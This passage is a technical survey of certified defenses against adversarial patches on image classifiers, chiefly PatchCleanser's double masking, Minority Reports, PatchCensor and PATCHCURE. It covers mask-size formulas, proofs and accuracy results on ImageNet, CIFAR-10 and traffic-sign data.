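Their example is a CIFAR-10 image at twice the resolution, with a 10×10 patch and a stride of 2. Away from the edges, the number of covering masks per axis depends on whether the patch starts at an even or an odd pixel:

| Mask side | Patch starts at an even pixel | Patch starts at an odd pixel |
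|---|---|---|
| 14 (p + 2s) | 3 | 2 |
| 15 (p + 3s − 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 16 (p + 3s) | 4 | 3 |

Along each axis, three masks of side 15 always cover the patch, but three masks of side 14 cover it only when it lines up with the grid. The exact formula for the mask side, p + 3s − 1 for patch side p and stride s, also removes a special case. McCoyd and colleagues use p + 3s only when the stride is greater than 1, because at stride 1 every patch starts at the same pixel as some mask and p + 2s is enough. At stride 1, the exact formula gives p + 2, which matches the seven pixels they use for a 5×5 patch.

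Doubling the stride along with the resolution keeps the number of predictions constant. When the masks extend past the border, the original 32-pixel image needs 30 starting points per axis, or 900 predictions. The 64-pixel image needs the same number with masks of side 15 at stride 2.

The border adds noticeably to the computation at larger strides as well. On the 224-pixel image, the grid of 256 masks of side 64 at stride 11 covers a 32×32 patch nine times only if the patch is away from the edges. To cover every patch nine times, an evenly spaced grid needs masks starting from pixel −22 to pixel 187 on each axis, which takes 20 masks per axis and 400 in all. The 400 predictions take about two seconds per photograph at the same speed, and are about eleven times the 36 that single coverage needs with masks of the same size.

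Huang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Minority Reports cannot scale to images like those of ImageNet, because it is hard to train and needs too much computation. They are right about the computation when the stride is one pixel. But the simplified detector that Xiang and colleagues ran on ImageNet shows that comparing masked predictions is feasible at this resolution if the defense doesn't require nine masks to cover every patch.

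## PatchCleanser: mask sizes set by a computing budget

In Minority Reports, the defender chooses the mask size and stride, and these determine the number of predictions. In PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, the defender instead decides how many masks per axis the available computing time allows, and a formula gives the smallest masks that still cover every patch. PatchCleanser covers each patch only once and uses a second round of masks to recover the correct label, whereas a detector would only raise an alert.

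### From a budget to a mask size

Since each mask covers s of the patch's n − p + 1 starting positions on an axis, k masks reach them all only if ks is at least n − p + 1. The smallest stride that achieves this, and the mask side that goes with it, are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1.

For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, smaller budgets than the default of six masks per axis require larger masks:

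| Masks per axis k | Stride s | Mask side m | Masks in all | Share of the image under one mask | Largest share under two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128 | 4 | 33% | 63% |
| 3 | 65 | 96 | 9 | 18% | 37% |
| 4 | 49 | 80 | 16 | 13% | 26% |
| 5 | 39 | 70 | 25 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 33 | 64 | 36 | 8% | 16% |

The last column matters because PatchCleanser applies its masks in pairs. In a set of four masks, a pair in opposite corners leaves little more than a third of the picture visible.

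The lower bound on the number of masks implies that no layout of k² square masks smaller than these can cover every patch. If the masks were one pixel smaller, the stride could be at most s − 1, and k masks per axis would no longer reach all the positions.

The formula rounds the stride up, so the grid sometimes needs fewer than k masks per axis. In the six-pixel row with p = 2, the patch has five positions. A budget of four masks gives a stride of ⌈5/4⌉ = 2, and three masks are enough at that stride. On the 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch, the smallest k that leaves a mask unused is 16, where the stride is 13 and 15 masks per axis are enough. The spare mask cannot be used to shrink the others, because a stride of 12 would need 17 masks.

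The PatchCleanser code (Princeton INSPIRE Research Group, 2021) also lets the user enter a stride directly. One of its example commands sets a stride of 32 for a 32-pixel patch. Six masks per axis at that stride cover only 192 of the 193 patch positions, so the program adds a seventh, which makes 49 masks in total, each 63 pixels wide. Starting from a budget of six masks per axis avoids the extra masks, because it makes each mask 64 pixels wide and needs only 36 of them.

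### Double masking

PatchCleanser settles a disagreement between masked predictions by masking the image again:

1. Classify the image under every mask in the set. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most frequent label, the majority. Every mask that gave a different label is a disagreer. For each disagreer, keep its mask on the image, add every mask in the set in turn, and classify the results. If they all agree, return the disagreer's label.
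3. If no disagreer passes this test, return the majority label.

In step 2, one of the added masks is the disagreer's own, so adding it leaves the masked image unchanged. If the second-round predictions all agree, they must therefore agree on the disagreer's first-round label.

The 6×6 toy image with nine 3×3 masks shows a dog, and the attacker puts a 2×2 patch on rows 1–2 and columns 2–3, where only one mask covers it. Suppose the patch makes the classifier predict "cat" under seven of the other masks and "fox" under the eighth. The first round then gives seven predictions of "cat", one of "fox" and, under the mask that covers the patch, one of "dog".

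The defense tests the two disagreers. The "fox" mask leaves some of the patch visible, but one of the nine added masks covers the patch. With both masks in place, the input is identical to the clean image under the same two masks, so the classifier predicts "dog". Pairing the "fox" mask with itself still gives "fox". Because the second-round predictions disagree, the defense rejects "fox".

The "dog" mask covers the whole patch, so all nine second-round predictions match those the classifier would make on the clean image with the same two masks. If all nine are correct, the defense returns "dog", even though eight of the nine first-round predictions were wrong.

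### The proof

The guarantee requires a covering mask set and two-mask correctness. Two-mask correctness means that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair can be the same mask twice, so two-mask correctness includes one-mask correctness.

Now let the attacker add any allowed patch. Xiang and colleagues show that the defense cannot return a wrong label at any of its three exits:

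- **All first-round labels agree.** Some mask covers the patch, and the prediction under it is correct. If all the labels agree, they are all correct.
- **A disagreer passes the second round.** Whatever mask the disagreer has left on the image, one of the added masks covers the patch. The prediction under that pair is correct, so the second-round predictions can agree only on the correct label. No disagreer with a wrong label passes.
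- **The defense falls back on the majority.** Suppose the majority label is wrong. The mask that covers the patch gave the correct label in the first round, so it is a disagreer. Every prediction in its second round is correct, and the defense would already have returned its label. The majority label must therefore be correct.

The proof uses covering twice. In the first round, it guarantees that the correct label appears. In the second, it guarantees that for every wrong disagreer, at least one mask produces a different label and so reveals the error. Neither step depends on the patch being square, so the same procedure works with mask sets for rectangular patches or for two patches.

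The proof doesn't require the fallback to be the most frequent label from the first round, so any label from that round would give an equally valid certificate. The choice matters for images without a certificate, where the most frequent label is the sensible guess.

### Why one-mask correctness is not enough

In the example, if the classifier mislabels the clean image under the "dog" mask and one other mask together, the second round for "dog" is no longer unanimous, so the defense discards the correct label and falls back on "cat". A mistake can also help a wrong disagreer pass the second round. If the classifier labels the clean image "fox" under the "fox" mask and the covering mask together, the prediction that should have ruled out "fox" now agrees with it.

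Both failures involve a mask that covers the patch, paired with another mask. In a grid of this kind, every mask has some patch position that only it covers, so the attacker can choose a position that exploits whichever pair fails.

In a note published with the code, the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group describes how to turn this into an attack. The attacker looks for a pair of masks that causes the clean image to be misclassified, places the patch where one of those masks will cover it, and designs the patch so that most of the first-round predictions agree on a wrong label. The group writes that this "shouldn't be too hard".

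Two-mask correctness can be hard for a classifier to achieve. In the six-pixel row, the masks on pixels 0–2 and 3–5 together hide everything, so the classifier would have to recognise a dog in a blank row. In two dimensions, more of the image stays visible. Two 3×3 masks hide at most half of the 6×6 image, and two of the 36 masks on a full-size photograph hide at most 16% of it.

### How many predictions it takes

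To certify an image, the defender checks the model's prediction under every pair of masks against the true label. The order of the masks in a pair makes no difference, since both write the same fill value. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs of a mask with itself, for a total of 666 checks. In general, K masks need K(K + 1)/2 checks, so four masks need 10 and nine need 45. At 192 predictions a second, 666 checks take about three and a half seconds per image, and certifying the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet takes about two days.

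Using the defense takes less computation than certifying it. A clean image on which all the masks agree needs only the 36 first-round predictions. Each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds up to 35 more. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues estimate that PatchCleanser's most accurate setting performs about 68 times as much arithmetic per clean photograph as the undefended network. That would fit 36 first-round predictions and, on average, slightly less than one such mask per photograph.

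An attacker can increase this number with a patch that produces a different wrong label in every partly covered view. Such a patch creates as many as 35 disagreers, so the defense may have to compute nearly all 666 predictions. The certificate still guarantees the right label, but it doesn't usefully limit how long the defense takes to produce it, which could matter in a moving car.

Xiang and colleagues describe a faster alternative, challenger masking, which narrows down the first-round predictions through pairwise comparisons. The defense picks two masks that gave different labels, one as the current candidate and the other as the challenger, and applies both at once. If the resulting label matches the challenger's, the challenger replaces the candidate; otherwise, the defense discards the challenger. This repeats until only one label remains.

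If the image has two-mask correctness, a mask that covers the patch never loses such a contest, because any pair that includes it gives the correct label. The certificates are therefore identical to those of double masking. Each contest eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. However, accuracy is lower on clean images without a certificate, because a wrong label can win by surviving a few contests, whereas in double masking it has to be predicted with every added mask. Xiang and colleagues kept double masking as their main method for its higher accuracy.

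### More masks, higher certified accuracy

The published results date from 2022. Xiang and colleagues tested different budgets on 5,000 random ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer and a 32×32 patch. The fast setting uses four masks and the accurate one uses 36:

| Masks in all | Mask side | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
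| 36 | 64 | 83.8% | 62.2% | 672 ms |

Both rows use the same patch, classifier and procedure, so the difference of about 18 points comes from the mask set alone. Gaining those points takes roughly eight and a half times the computing time. Clean accuracy hardly changes, because the defense can label a clean image correctly even if the classifier errs under some pairs of masks.

Even the fast setting performed much better than earlier recovery defenses. The best of those on ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and certified 26.0% of images against the same patch.

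Certified accuracy rises quickly with the first few additional masks and then levels off. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) report that their transformer, trained by the original recipe, reached 55.2% with nine masks and 61.2% with 36. Compared with the 44.3% for four masks, this suggests that the first five extra masks add about 11 points and the next 27 only about six, although the networks come from separate training runs. The gains shrink because each additional mask per axis reduces the mask size by less. Going from two masks per axis to three reduces the share of the image under one mask from 33% to 18%, while going from five to six reduces it only from 10% to 8%.

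In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues retested PatchCleanser with a transformer trained only on the standard ImageNet images, without the larger collection used for pretraining in 2022. The more accurate setting certified 61.1% of the images at 2.1 images a second, and a faster one certified 55.1% at 12.5 a second. The extra training data therefore contributed little to the original result.

### Larger patches and overestimated ones

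With the budget fixed at 36 masks, a larger patch bound requires larger masks. The certified accuracies are again for the transformer on ImageNet:

| Patch side p | Patch's share of the image | Mask side m | Mask's share of the image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2% | 64 | 8% | 62.1% |
| 39 | 3% | 69 | 9% | 59.0% |
| 64 | 8% | 90 | 16% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 25% | 130 | 34% | 20.5% |

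Clean accuracy stays high for much larger patches and is still above 80% for the 112-pixel patch. At a patch bound of 192 pixels, the formula gives masks 197 pixels on a side, which hide more than three quarters of the image. Clean accuracy then drops to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

In the same results, overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy but barely changes clean accuracy. Suppose the real patch is 32 pixels wide but the defender plans for 64. The certification check depends only on the masks, which are sized for the larger patch, so certified accuracy is 46.1% whichever of the two patches the attacker uses. Doubling the estimated width, which quadruples the area, therefore lowers certified accuracy by about 16 points.

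Mask size only partly explains the falling numbers. The 36 masks for the 112-pixel patch are 130 pixels wide, almost the same as the four 128-pixel masks in the fast setting, yet PatchCleanser certified 44.3% of the images with the four masks and only 20.5% with the 36. An image has to pass 10 checks with four masks and 666 with 36, and the larger grid places several masks directly over the middle of the picture, where the object usually is. For a given patch, adding masks still raises certified accuracy because the masks shrink, even though the number of checks grows.

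### Where the guarantee loses accuracy

The undefended transformer labels 84.8% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. With the same 36 masks, the simplified Minority Reports detector certifies 74.3% at its strictest setting, which requires only one-mask correctness. PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% because it requires correct labels under every pair of masks.

So placing one mask on the image lowers accuracy by about ten points. Part of this loss comes from the s − 1 extra pixels that the mask hides on each axis. The patch occupies 1,024 pixels and the mask hides 4,096, so a mask a quarter of the size would be enough if the patch's position were known. PatchCleanser can reduce the excess only by using more masks, and it cannot use enough of them within the computing budget to remove the excess completely.

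Adding the second mask loses another 12 points. The attacker has only one patch, and one mask is enough to remove it, but the proof requires the other mask to distinguish the correct prediction from the wrong ones. Two masks can hide eight times the area of the patch. This loss comes from returning a label under attack instead of raising an alert, and it is smaller when the detector has to avoid false alarms.

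Assuming that the attacker controls every partly covered view can also reduce the number of images certified. To see how large this loss might be, Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs. PatchCleanser certified 63.6% of them. It labelled 77.2% correctly when the attack tried one random patch position per image, and 69.9% when the attack tried ten positions and optimised the patch for longer. The undefended network labelled 1.7% and 0% correctly under the same two attacks.

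Accuracy under the strongest possible attack therefore lies between 63.6% and 69.9% on these photographs. The worst-case assumption lowers the certified figure by at most about six points, and probably by fewer, because the attacker designed the patches against the undefended network rather than double masking. Few of PatchCleanser's uncertified ImageNet images can be secure, whereas McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many of theirs were.

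Certified accuracy is lower for photographs of small objects because a 32×32 patch can cover the whole object. It also varies widely between classes. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of a hamster or an African hunting dog, but only 4% of those labelled "screen".

### The same masks with a better-trained classifier

Once the defender has fixed the patch bound and the computing budget, the masks cannot get any smaller, so any further improvement must come from the classifier. Xiang and colleagues train theirs with Cutout, a standard technique that blanks out random squares of the training images. They use two squares, each 128 pixels on a side, which is larger than any of the 36 masks.

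How much the special training helps depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, it raised the transformer's certified accuracy from 59.4% to 62.1%, and that of ResNet, an older type of network, from 41.6% to 53.0%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in which each image centres on one digit, it raised ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3% against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. ResNet's clean accuracy on SVHN was already 96.6% without the training, so a classifier can be highly accurate on whole images and still have almost no certified accuracy.

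Saha and colleagues replaced the random squares with the masks that increase the classifier's error most. Searching all 666 pairs for every training image would take too long, so their method, Greedy Cutout, first finds the mask that causes the largest error and then finds the worst mask to add to it. The two searches together take 71 predictions per image.

A shortcut reduces this to about 26. For a 39-pixel patch, the budget formula gives nine masks of side 100 or 36 masks of side 69. At these sizes, four of the smaller masks exactly fill each larger one, so the search can start with the nine large masks and then check only the four small masks inside the worst one.

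The transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet against this patch improved with both mask sets:

| Training | 9 masks | 36 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Random Cutout | 52.5% | 58.1% |
| Greedy Cutout | 57.7% | 62.3% |

With the better training, nine masks did almost as well as 36 had before. Clean accuracy fell by a little over one point. The defender runs the search only during training, while a larger mask set adds computation for every photograph afterwards.

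Traffic signs pose the same problem as house numbers. Saxena and colleagues' 2026 defense leaves PatchCleanser's procedure unchanged. For training, they draw pairs of masks at random from the defense's own set, and half of the time one of the two comes from the central 4×4 part of the grid. Both experiments use 36 masks against a patch that covers 2.4% of the image. The masks are 9 pixels wide for a 5-pixel patch and 38 pixels wide for a 20-pixel patch.

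| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with the defense | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under a test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 32-pixel images | ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, 32-pixel images | with mask pairs | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, 128-pixel images | ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, 128-pixel images | with mask pairs | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

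With ordinary training, the small network received no certificates for the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. Double masking made results under attack slightly worse. The two ordinarily trained networks scored about 76% with no defense.

The last column is weaker evidence than the certified accuracy because Saxena and colleagues designed each patch against the undefended network and put it at a random position. An attacker who knows the defense could do better, and the certificates cover that attacker too. The certificates come from 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and one training run per network, but gains of more than 50 points are far too large to be due to chance.

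The comparison doesn't show how much training on the defense's own masks contributes to the improvement. Saxena and colleagues call their baseline the original PatchCleanser, but its networks were not trained on masked images, whereas Xiang and colleagues train with Cutout by default. On SVHN, Cutout alone produced a gain of similar size. On ImageNet, Saha and colleagues found that training with random pairs from the defense's mask set worked about as well as Cutout, with certified accuracies of 58.3% and 58.1% for 36 masks. Cutout might therefore have produced much of the improvement on traffic signs too.

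## Resized images, transformer tokens and feature maps

The covering rule compares a patch and a mask on the same grid of pixels, but in practice their grids may differ. An attacker may alter a photograph before a program resizes it for the classifier. Some defenses mask the blocks of pixels that a transformer processes as units, or the features inside a network, instead of single pixels. The defender then has to work out how many cells of the mask's grid the patch can affect, round up, and use the result as the patch bound. If that number is even one cell too small, the masks can fail to cover the patch in some positions.

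### Higher resolution

Doubling a camera's resolution doubles the number of pixels along each side of the same sticker. A patch that covers about 2% of the picture measures 64×64 pixels on a 448×448 image, instead of 32×32 on a 224×224 image. For six masks per axis, the budget formula gives a stride of ⌈385/6⌉ = 65 and a mask side of 64 + 65 − 1 = 128. The larger image still needs 36 masks, and each still hides 8% of the picture.

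Scaling n, p and s up by the same whole-number factor does not change the number of masks per axis, ⌈(n − p + 1)/s⌉. This number equals ⌊(n − p)/s⌋ + 1, and the factor cancels from the fraction. With other factors, p and s need rounding, which may add or remove a mask.

At stride 1, the number of masks grows roughly with the square of the resolution. The patch has 385 starting positions per axis on the larger image instead of 193, so the count rises from 37,249 to 148,225.

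### When the attacker acts before resizing

The classifiers in the *PatchCleanser* experiments take 224×224-pixel images. Xiang and colleagues therefore enlarge the 32×32 CIFAR-10 images by a factor of seven, which turns a 5×5 patch into a 35×35 square. For a patch bound of 35 and six masks per axis, the formula gives a stride of 32 and a mask side of 66.

However, the patch also affects the colour of new pixels just outside that square, because the enlargement uses bicubic interpolation. This method calculates each new pixel from the four nearest original pixels on each axis.

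On the scale of the original image, new pixel j lies at (j + ½)/7 − ½, and its value depends on the original pixels less than two places away. If the patch occupies original pixels u to u + 4, it can affect new pixels 7u − 10 to 7u + 44. This 55-pixel range extends ten pixels past the 35-pixel square on each side.

The outermost of these pixels take about 1% of their value from the patch. Changing the patch from black to white shifts them by two or three of the 256 brightness levels, which probably wouldn't change a real classifier's prediction. But the certificate's proof requires the masked attacked and masked clean images to be identical, so even a two-level difference invalidates it.

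Masks of side 66 at stride 32 are guaranteed to cover only regions up to 66 − 32 + 1 = 35 pixels wide. A 5-pixel patch has 28 starting positions per axis on the original image, and for 13 of them no mask covers everything the patch affects. In two dimensions, 559 of the 784 positions, or 71%, have no covering mask.

One remedy is to use 55 as the patch bound. The stride is then ⌈170/6⌉ = 29 and the mask side is 55 + 29 − 1 = 83. Other kinds of interpolation spread the patch less and need smaller masks:

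| Interpolation | Pixels affected per axis | Mask side for 36 masks | Share of the image under one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copies one original pixel) | 35 | 66 | 9% |
| Bilinear (mixes two per axis) | 41 | 71 | 10% |
| Bicubic (mixes four per axis) | 55 | 83 | 14% |

Masking the original image and resizing it afterwards is simpler. The resizing step is then part of the classifier F, and the usual proof applies. A mask that covers the patch on the 32-pixel grid makes the attacked and clean images identical, and they remain identical after resizing. Interpolation blurs the edge of the mask into the picture, but in the same way for both images. On the original grid, each of 36 masks needs to be only 9 pixels on a side, the size Saxena and colleagues use for their traffic signs. Each mask hides 8% of the image, less than any mask in the table.

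Most photographs are shrunk before classification, and the patch then spreads much less. Suppose bicubic interpolation halves a 448-pixel image and, as is usual when shrinking, averages over a wider area of the original. A 64-pixel patch then affects up to 36 pixels per axis instead of 32. Each of the 36 masks must grow from 64 to 67 pixels wide, a small increase that makes the guarantee hold for the original photograph too.

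### Which grid the published certificates use

*PatchCleanser* formally defines the patch region and the mask as having the same shape as the image and compares them entry by entry, so its theorem applies to patches on the grid where the defense places its masks. For ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues resize and crop the photographs to 224×224 pixels, and their 32×32 patch is 2% of the cropped image. For CIFAR-10, they specify patches of 0.4% and 2.4% of the pixels, which fit both the original image, as 2×2 and 5×5 pixels, and the enlarged one, as 14×14 and 35×35.

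In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues specify a 2% patch "on the resized 224×224 images" for their CIFAR-10 results, which include a run of PatchCleanser with 98.0% clean and 86.5% certified accuracy. That certified accuracy therefore applies to an attacker who changes the resized image. The covering argument holds because the masks and the patch are on the same grid.

The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who changes the 32-pixel original. After bicubic enlargement, one altered pixel affects 27 pixels per axis, and a 2×2 patch affects 34. Masks designed for 32-pixel patches on the enlarged image therefore guarantee protection only against a one-pixel patch on the original. This matters for physical attacks, because a sticker on a real object is in the photograph before it is resized.

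### From pixels to tokens

A vision transformer divides the image into square blocks, often 16×16 pixels, and converts each block into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes as a unit. With 16×16 blocks, a 224×224 image gives 14×14 tokens. PatchCensor, the detector by Huang and colleagues, masks whole tokens, so its patch bound must also be measured in tokens.

In the worst case, the patch begins on the last pixel of a token. Its other p − 1 pixels then reach into ⌈(p − 1)/t⌉ further tokens, where t is the side of a token in pixels. The patch can therefore touch up to

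⌈(p − 1)/t⌉ + 1

tokens per axis. For p = 32 and t = 16, that makes three. A block of 3×3 tokens fits on the grid in 12 × 12 = 144 positions, so PatchCensor needs 144 masks.

A 33-pixel patch also touches at most three tokens, but a 34-pixel patch can touch four. The mask then has to grow from 48×48 to 64×64 pixels, which increases its area by 78%. The number of masks falls to 11 × 11 = 121, because a larger mask has fewer possible positions.

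The pixel rule applies with the stride set to the token width t. A mask that moves one token at a time must be at least p + t − 1 pixels wide, and its width must be a multiple of t because it consists of whole tokens. With t = 16, a mask for p = 32 needs 47 pixels, which round up to 48. For p = 33 it needs exactly 48, and for p = 34 it needs 49, which round up to 64.

Huang and colleagues use the slightly different formula ⌈p/t⌉ + 1, which already gives four tokens for a 33-pixel patch. This error is safe because it only makes some masks larger than necessary, and it doesn't affect their main results, which are for patches whose sides are multiples of 16 pixels.

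PatchCensor also describes its masking strategy as optimal, with a minimal number of masks. That is true for blocks of 3×3 tokens, because each block has a patch position that touches all of its tokens, so no other block covers it. But 36 blocks of 4×4 tokens, moved two tokens at a time, cover the same patches. They hide the same 64-pixel squares as PatchCleanser's default masks do when spaced 32 pixels apart. PatchCensor therefore makes four times as many predictions to hide 5% of the image at a time instead of 8%.

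### Removing tokens from the computation

PatchCensor applies its mask inside a transformer instead of painting a grey square over the image. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token a weighted mix of information from the others. The network determines the label from an extra token that belongs to no part of the image. To mask a block, PatchCensor prevents the other tokens from attending to the tokens in it, so the network calculates its attention weights as if those tokens did not exist.

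The proof requires masked tokens to be cut off from visible ones in every layer. If a visible token could attend to a masked one in the first layer, it might carry the patch's content into the second. With the masked tokens cut off throughout, the attacked and clean images give the same values for all visible tokens, and therefore the same label. This replaces the identity M(x′) = M(x) used for pixel masks, and no fill value is needed.

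Huang and colleagues tested a transformer on ImageNet, both without further training and after fine-tuning it on images with missing blocks. The patch sides below were calculated from the percentages they report, and the numbers of masks from their formula. PatchCensor also makes one prediction on the unmasked image.

| Patch side in pixels | Tokens under one mask | Masks | Certified accuracy, no fine-tuning | Certified accuracy, fine-tuned |
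|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2×2 | 169 | 72.0% | 73.7% |
| 32 | 3×3 | 144 | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| 48 | 4×4 | 121 | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| 64 | 5×5 | 100 | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| 80 | 6×6 | 81 | 50.5% | 55.4% |
| 96 | 7×7 | 64 | 44.1% | 50.7% |
| 112 | 8×8 | 49 | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Each certificate is valid for a patch one pixel larger than the size listed in the first column, because the masks cover 17, 33, 49 pixels and so on. For larger patches, the defense needs fewer predictions but certifies fewer images. Fine-tuning adds less than two points for the smallest patch and more than eight for the largest.

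The results without fine-tuning suggest that transformers cope well with missing tokens. Huang and colleagues also adapted Minority Reports to use the same number of masks on a ResNet-50 with nearly the same accuracy on whole images. Against the 32-pixel patch, that version certified only 56.0% without fine-tuning and 56.3% with it. The two defenses differ in both network and masking method, so the comparison doesn't show which accounts for the gap of more than ten points. On CIFAR-10, with fine-tuning and patches covering a quarter of the image, the ResNet did better, certifying 65.6% compared with 55.9% for PatchCensor.

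On traffic signs, fine-tuning matters much more. Against a 2% patch, it raised PatchCensor's certified accuracy from 40.9% to 70.3%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the sign fills most of the picture, so a missing block usually removes part of the sign.

Removing tokens has no clear advantage over painting grey squares over the image. The simplified Minority Reports detector, which uses 36 grey masks, certified 74.3% of ImageNet photographs against the same 32-pixel patch. PatchCensor certified 69.4%, although each of its masks hides a smaller area. Part of the difference probably comes from the networks, because the undefended transformer in the grey-mask experiment was about two points more accurate and its training included images with large blanked-out squares.

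In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Huang and colleagues define the attack as a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, but the defense masks tokens, which exist only after the image is resized to the transformer's input size. On a 224-pixel input, the patch becomes a 35-pixel square that touches up to four tokens per axis. If the resizing is bicubic, the patch can affect 55 pixels per axis and therefore five tokens, so masks of 4×4 tokens would be too small to cover its effect if the attacker changes the image before resizing.

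### Agreement on the wrong label

Huang and colleagues also give an example of an attack on an uncertified image. For a clean photograph of a mud turtle, 69 of the 122 predictions were correct and the other 53 were "terrapin". The total of 122 fits 121 masks of 4×4 tokens plus one prediction on the unmasked image. With an adversarial patch added to the photograph, all 122 predictions were "terrapin", and PatchCensor accepted the wrong label without a warning.

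The masks covered the patch, but the classifier had already made this mistake on the clean image under the same masks. Turtles and terrapins are hard to tell apart even for people. An attacker has the same opportunity with any pair of similar classes.

### Token size and speed

Larger tokens reduce the number of masks. With 32-pixel tokens, a 224×224 image has a 7×7 grid, and a 32-pixel patch touches at most two tokens along each axis. A 2×2 block of tokens can therefore cover the patch, and the 36 possible blocks are the same 64-pixel squares as before. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Huang and colleagues found that a transformer with 32-pixel tokens was much faster than one with 16-pixel tokens and certified about as many images.

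The drawback of larger tokens is coarser rounding of the mask size. To cover a 47-pixel patch, a network with 16-pixel tokens has to mask 64 pixels per axis, while one with 32-pixel tokens has to mask 96. The network itself can also be smaller. Among three transformers with 16-pixel tokens, the smallest was the fastest and had the highest certified accuracy.

*ViP*, by Li, Zhang and Xie, uses vision transformers for both detection and recovery within one framework. The comparison in *PATCHCURE* lists ViP's certified detection accuracy on ImageNet as 74.6%, practically the same as the 74.3% for the detector with grey masks. Both process about 2.5 images per second.

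For recovery, ViP is much weaker than PatchCleanser. Its most robust version certifies 40.4% of images at 0.8 images per second, while PatchCleanser certifies 61.1% at 2.1 images per second. Xiang and colleagues group ViP's recovery method with defenses that show the network only a small part of the image at a time and take a majority vote. Each vote therefore uses much less of the image than a PatchCleanser prediction, in which two masks hide at most 16% of the image.

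### How far a patch spreads inside a network

Masking the input requires running the whole network once for every mask. PatchGuard++ and PATCHCURE avoid most of this computation by running the first part of the network once and masking its output, a grid of values called a feature map. The rest of the network, which may be very small, then processes each masked version.

This does not work with an ordinary transformer, because after just one layer every token may contain information from the patch. Both defenses therefore use networks in which each feature depends on only part of the image, known as its receptive field.

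Let each field be r pixels wide, and let the fields of neighbouring features start d pixels apart. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues state that a patch of side p can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/d⌉

features per axis, and credit the proof to PatchGuard, an earlier defense from the same group. The formula follows from counting starting points. A field overlaps the patch if it starts at most r − 1 pixels before the patch and no later than the patch's last pixel. That leaves p + r − 1 possible starting points, and since fields start only every d pixels, at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/d⌉ of them belong to a feature.

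The token formula is the special case in which each feature depends on a single token, so r = d = t and the result is ⌈(p + t − 1)/t⌉ = ⌈(p − 1)/t⌉ + 1. If each feature is a single pixel, r = d = 1 and the result is p.

On a feature map, the patch bound is the number of affected features. The covering rule and the proof then apply as they do to an image.

A wider receptive field gives each feature more information but enlarges the window. BagNet, a convolutional network with small receptive fields, spaces them 8 pixels apart. For a 32-pixel patch, the window spans six features per axis with 17-pixel fields, eight with 33-pixel fields and ten with 45-pixel fields. With BagNet in PATCHCURE, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 42% to 44% for the two smaller fields (two tables in the paper differ on which was higher) and about 35% for the largest. Clean accuracy rose from 65.4% with the smallest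 field to 72.4% with the largest.

### Transformers with local attention

PATCHCURE also uses transformers that divide the tokens into groups and allow attention only within each group. One version uses blocks of 2×2 tokens, so every feature has a receptive field of 32×32 pixels. Two others use strips one or two tokens wide that run across the whole image.

All the tokens in a group have the same field, and the next group's field starts a full group width away, unlike the sliding fields of a convolutional network. The window formula should therefore count groups, with r and d both equal to the width of a group.

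When groups are two tokens wide, a 34-pixel patch on pixels 31 to 64 touches three groups, so it can affect six tokens. The formula gives only five with r = 32 and token spacing d = 16. Both calculations give four tokens for the 32-pixel patch in the main experiments.

The following ImageNet results are for recovery, with double masking applied to the final feature map.

| Attention groups | Mask for a 32-pixel patch | Share hidden by one mask | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
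|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips, two tokens wide | strip, four tokens wide | 29% | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
| Strips, one token wide | strip, three tokens wide | 21% | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |
| Blocks of 2×2 tokens | 4×4 tokens | 8% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158 |
| No groups (PatchCleanser) | 64×64 pixels | 8% | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest version is about 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser and almost as fast as the undefended transformer, but it loses about 17 points of certified accuracy and four points of clean accuracy.

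Part of the gain in certified accuracy over PatchGuard comes from the masks. With the same two-token strips and at about the same speed, double masking on the feature map certifies nearly twice as many images as PatchGuard's method of combining features, which certifies 23.1%.

### Why feature masking loses accuracy

PATCHCURE can also apply its masks earlier in the network. The layers before the masks use local attention and run only once, while the layers after them use ordinary attention and run once for each masked version. With two-token strips, moving the masks from the end of the network to after the ninth of its 12 attention layers reduces the speed from 190 to 58 images per second and raises certified accuracy only from 44.2% to 46.7%.

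If the masks come before the first attention layer, all 12 layers use ordinary attention. Any remaining difference between the versions must then come from their masks, including the masks in training. Moving the mask one group at a time takes six positions for the wider strips, 12 for the narrower ones and 36 for the blocks:

| Masks before the first attention layer | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
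|---|---|---|
| 6 strips, four tokens wide | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| 12 strips, three tokens wide | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| 36 blocks of 4×4 tokens | 61.6% | 2.0 |

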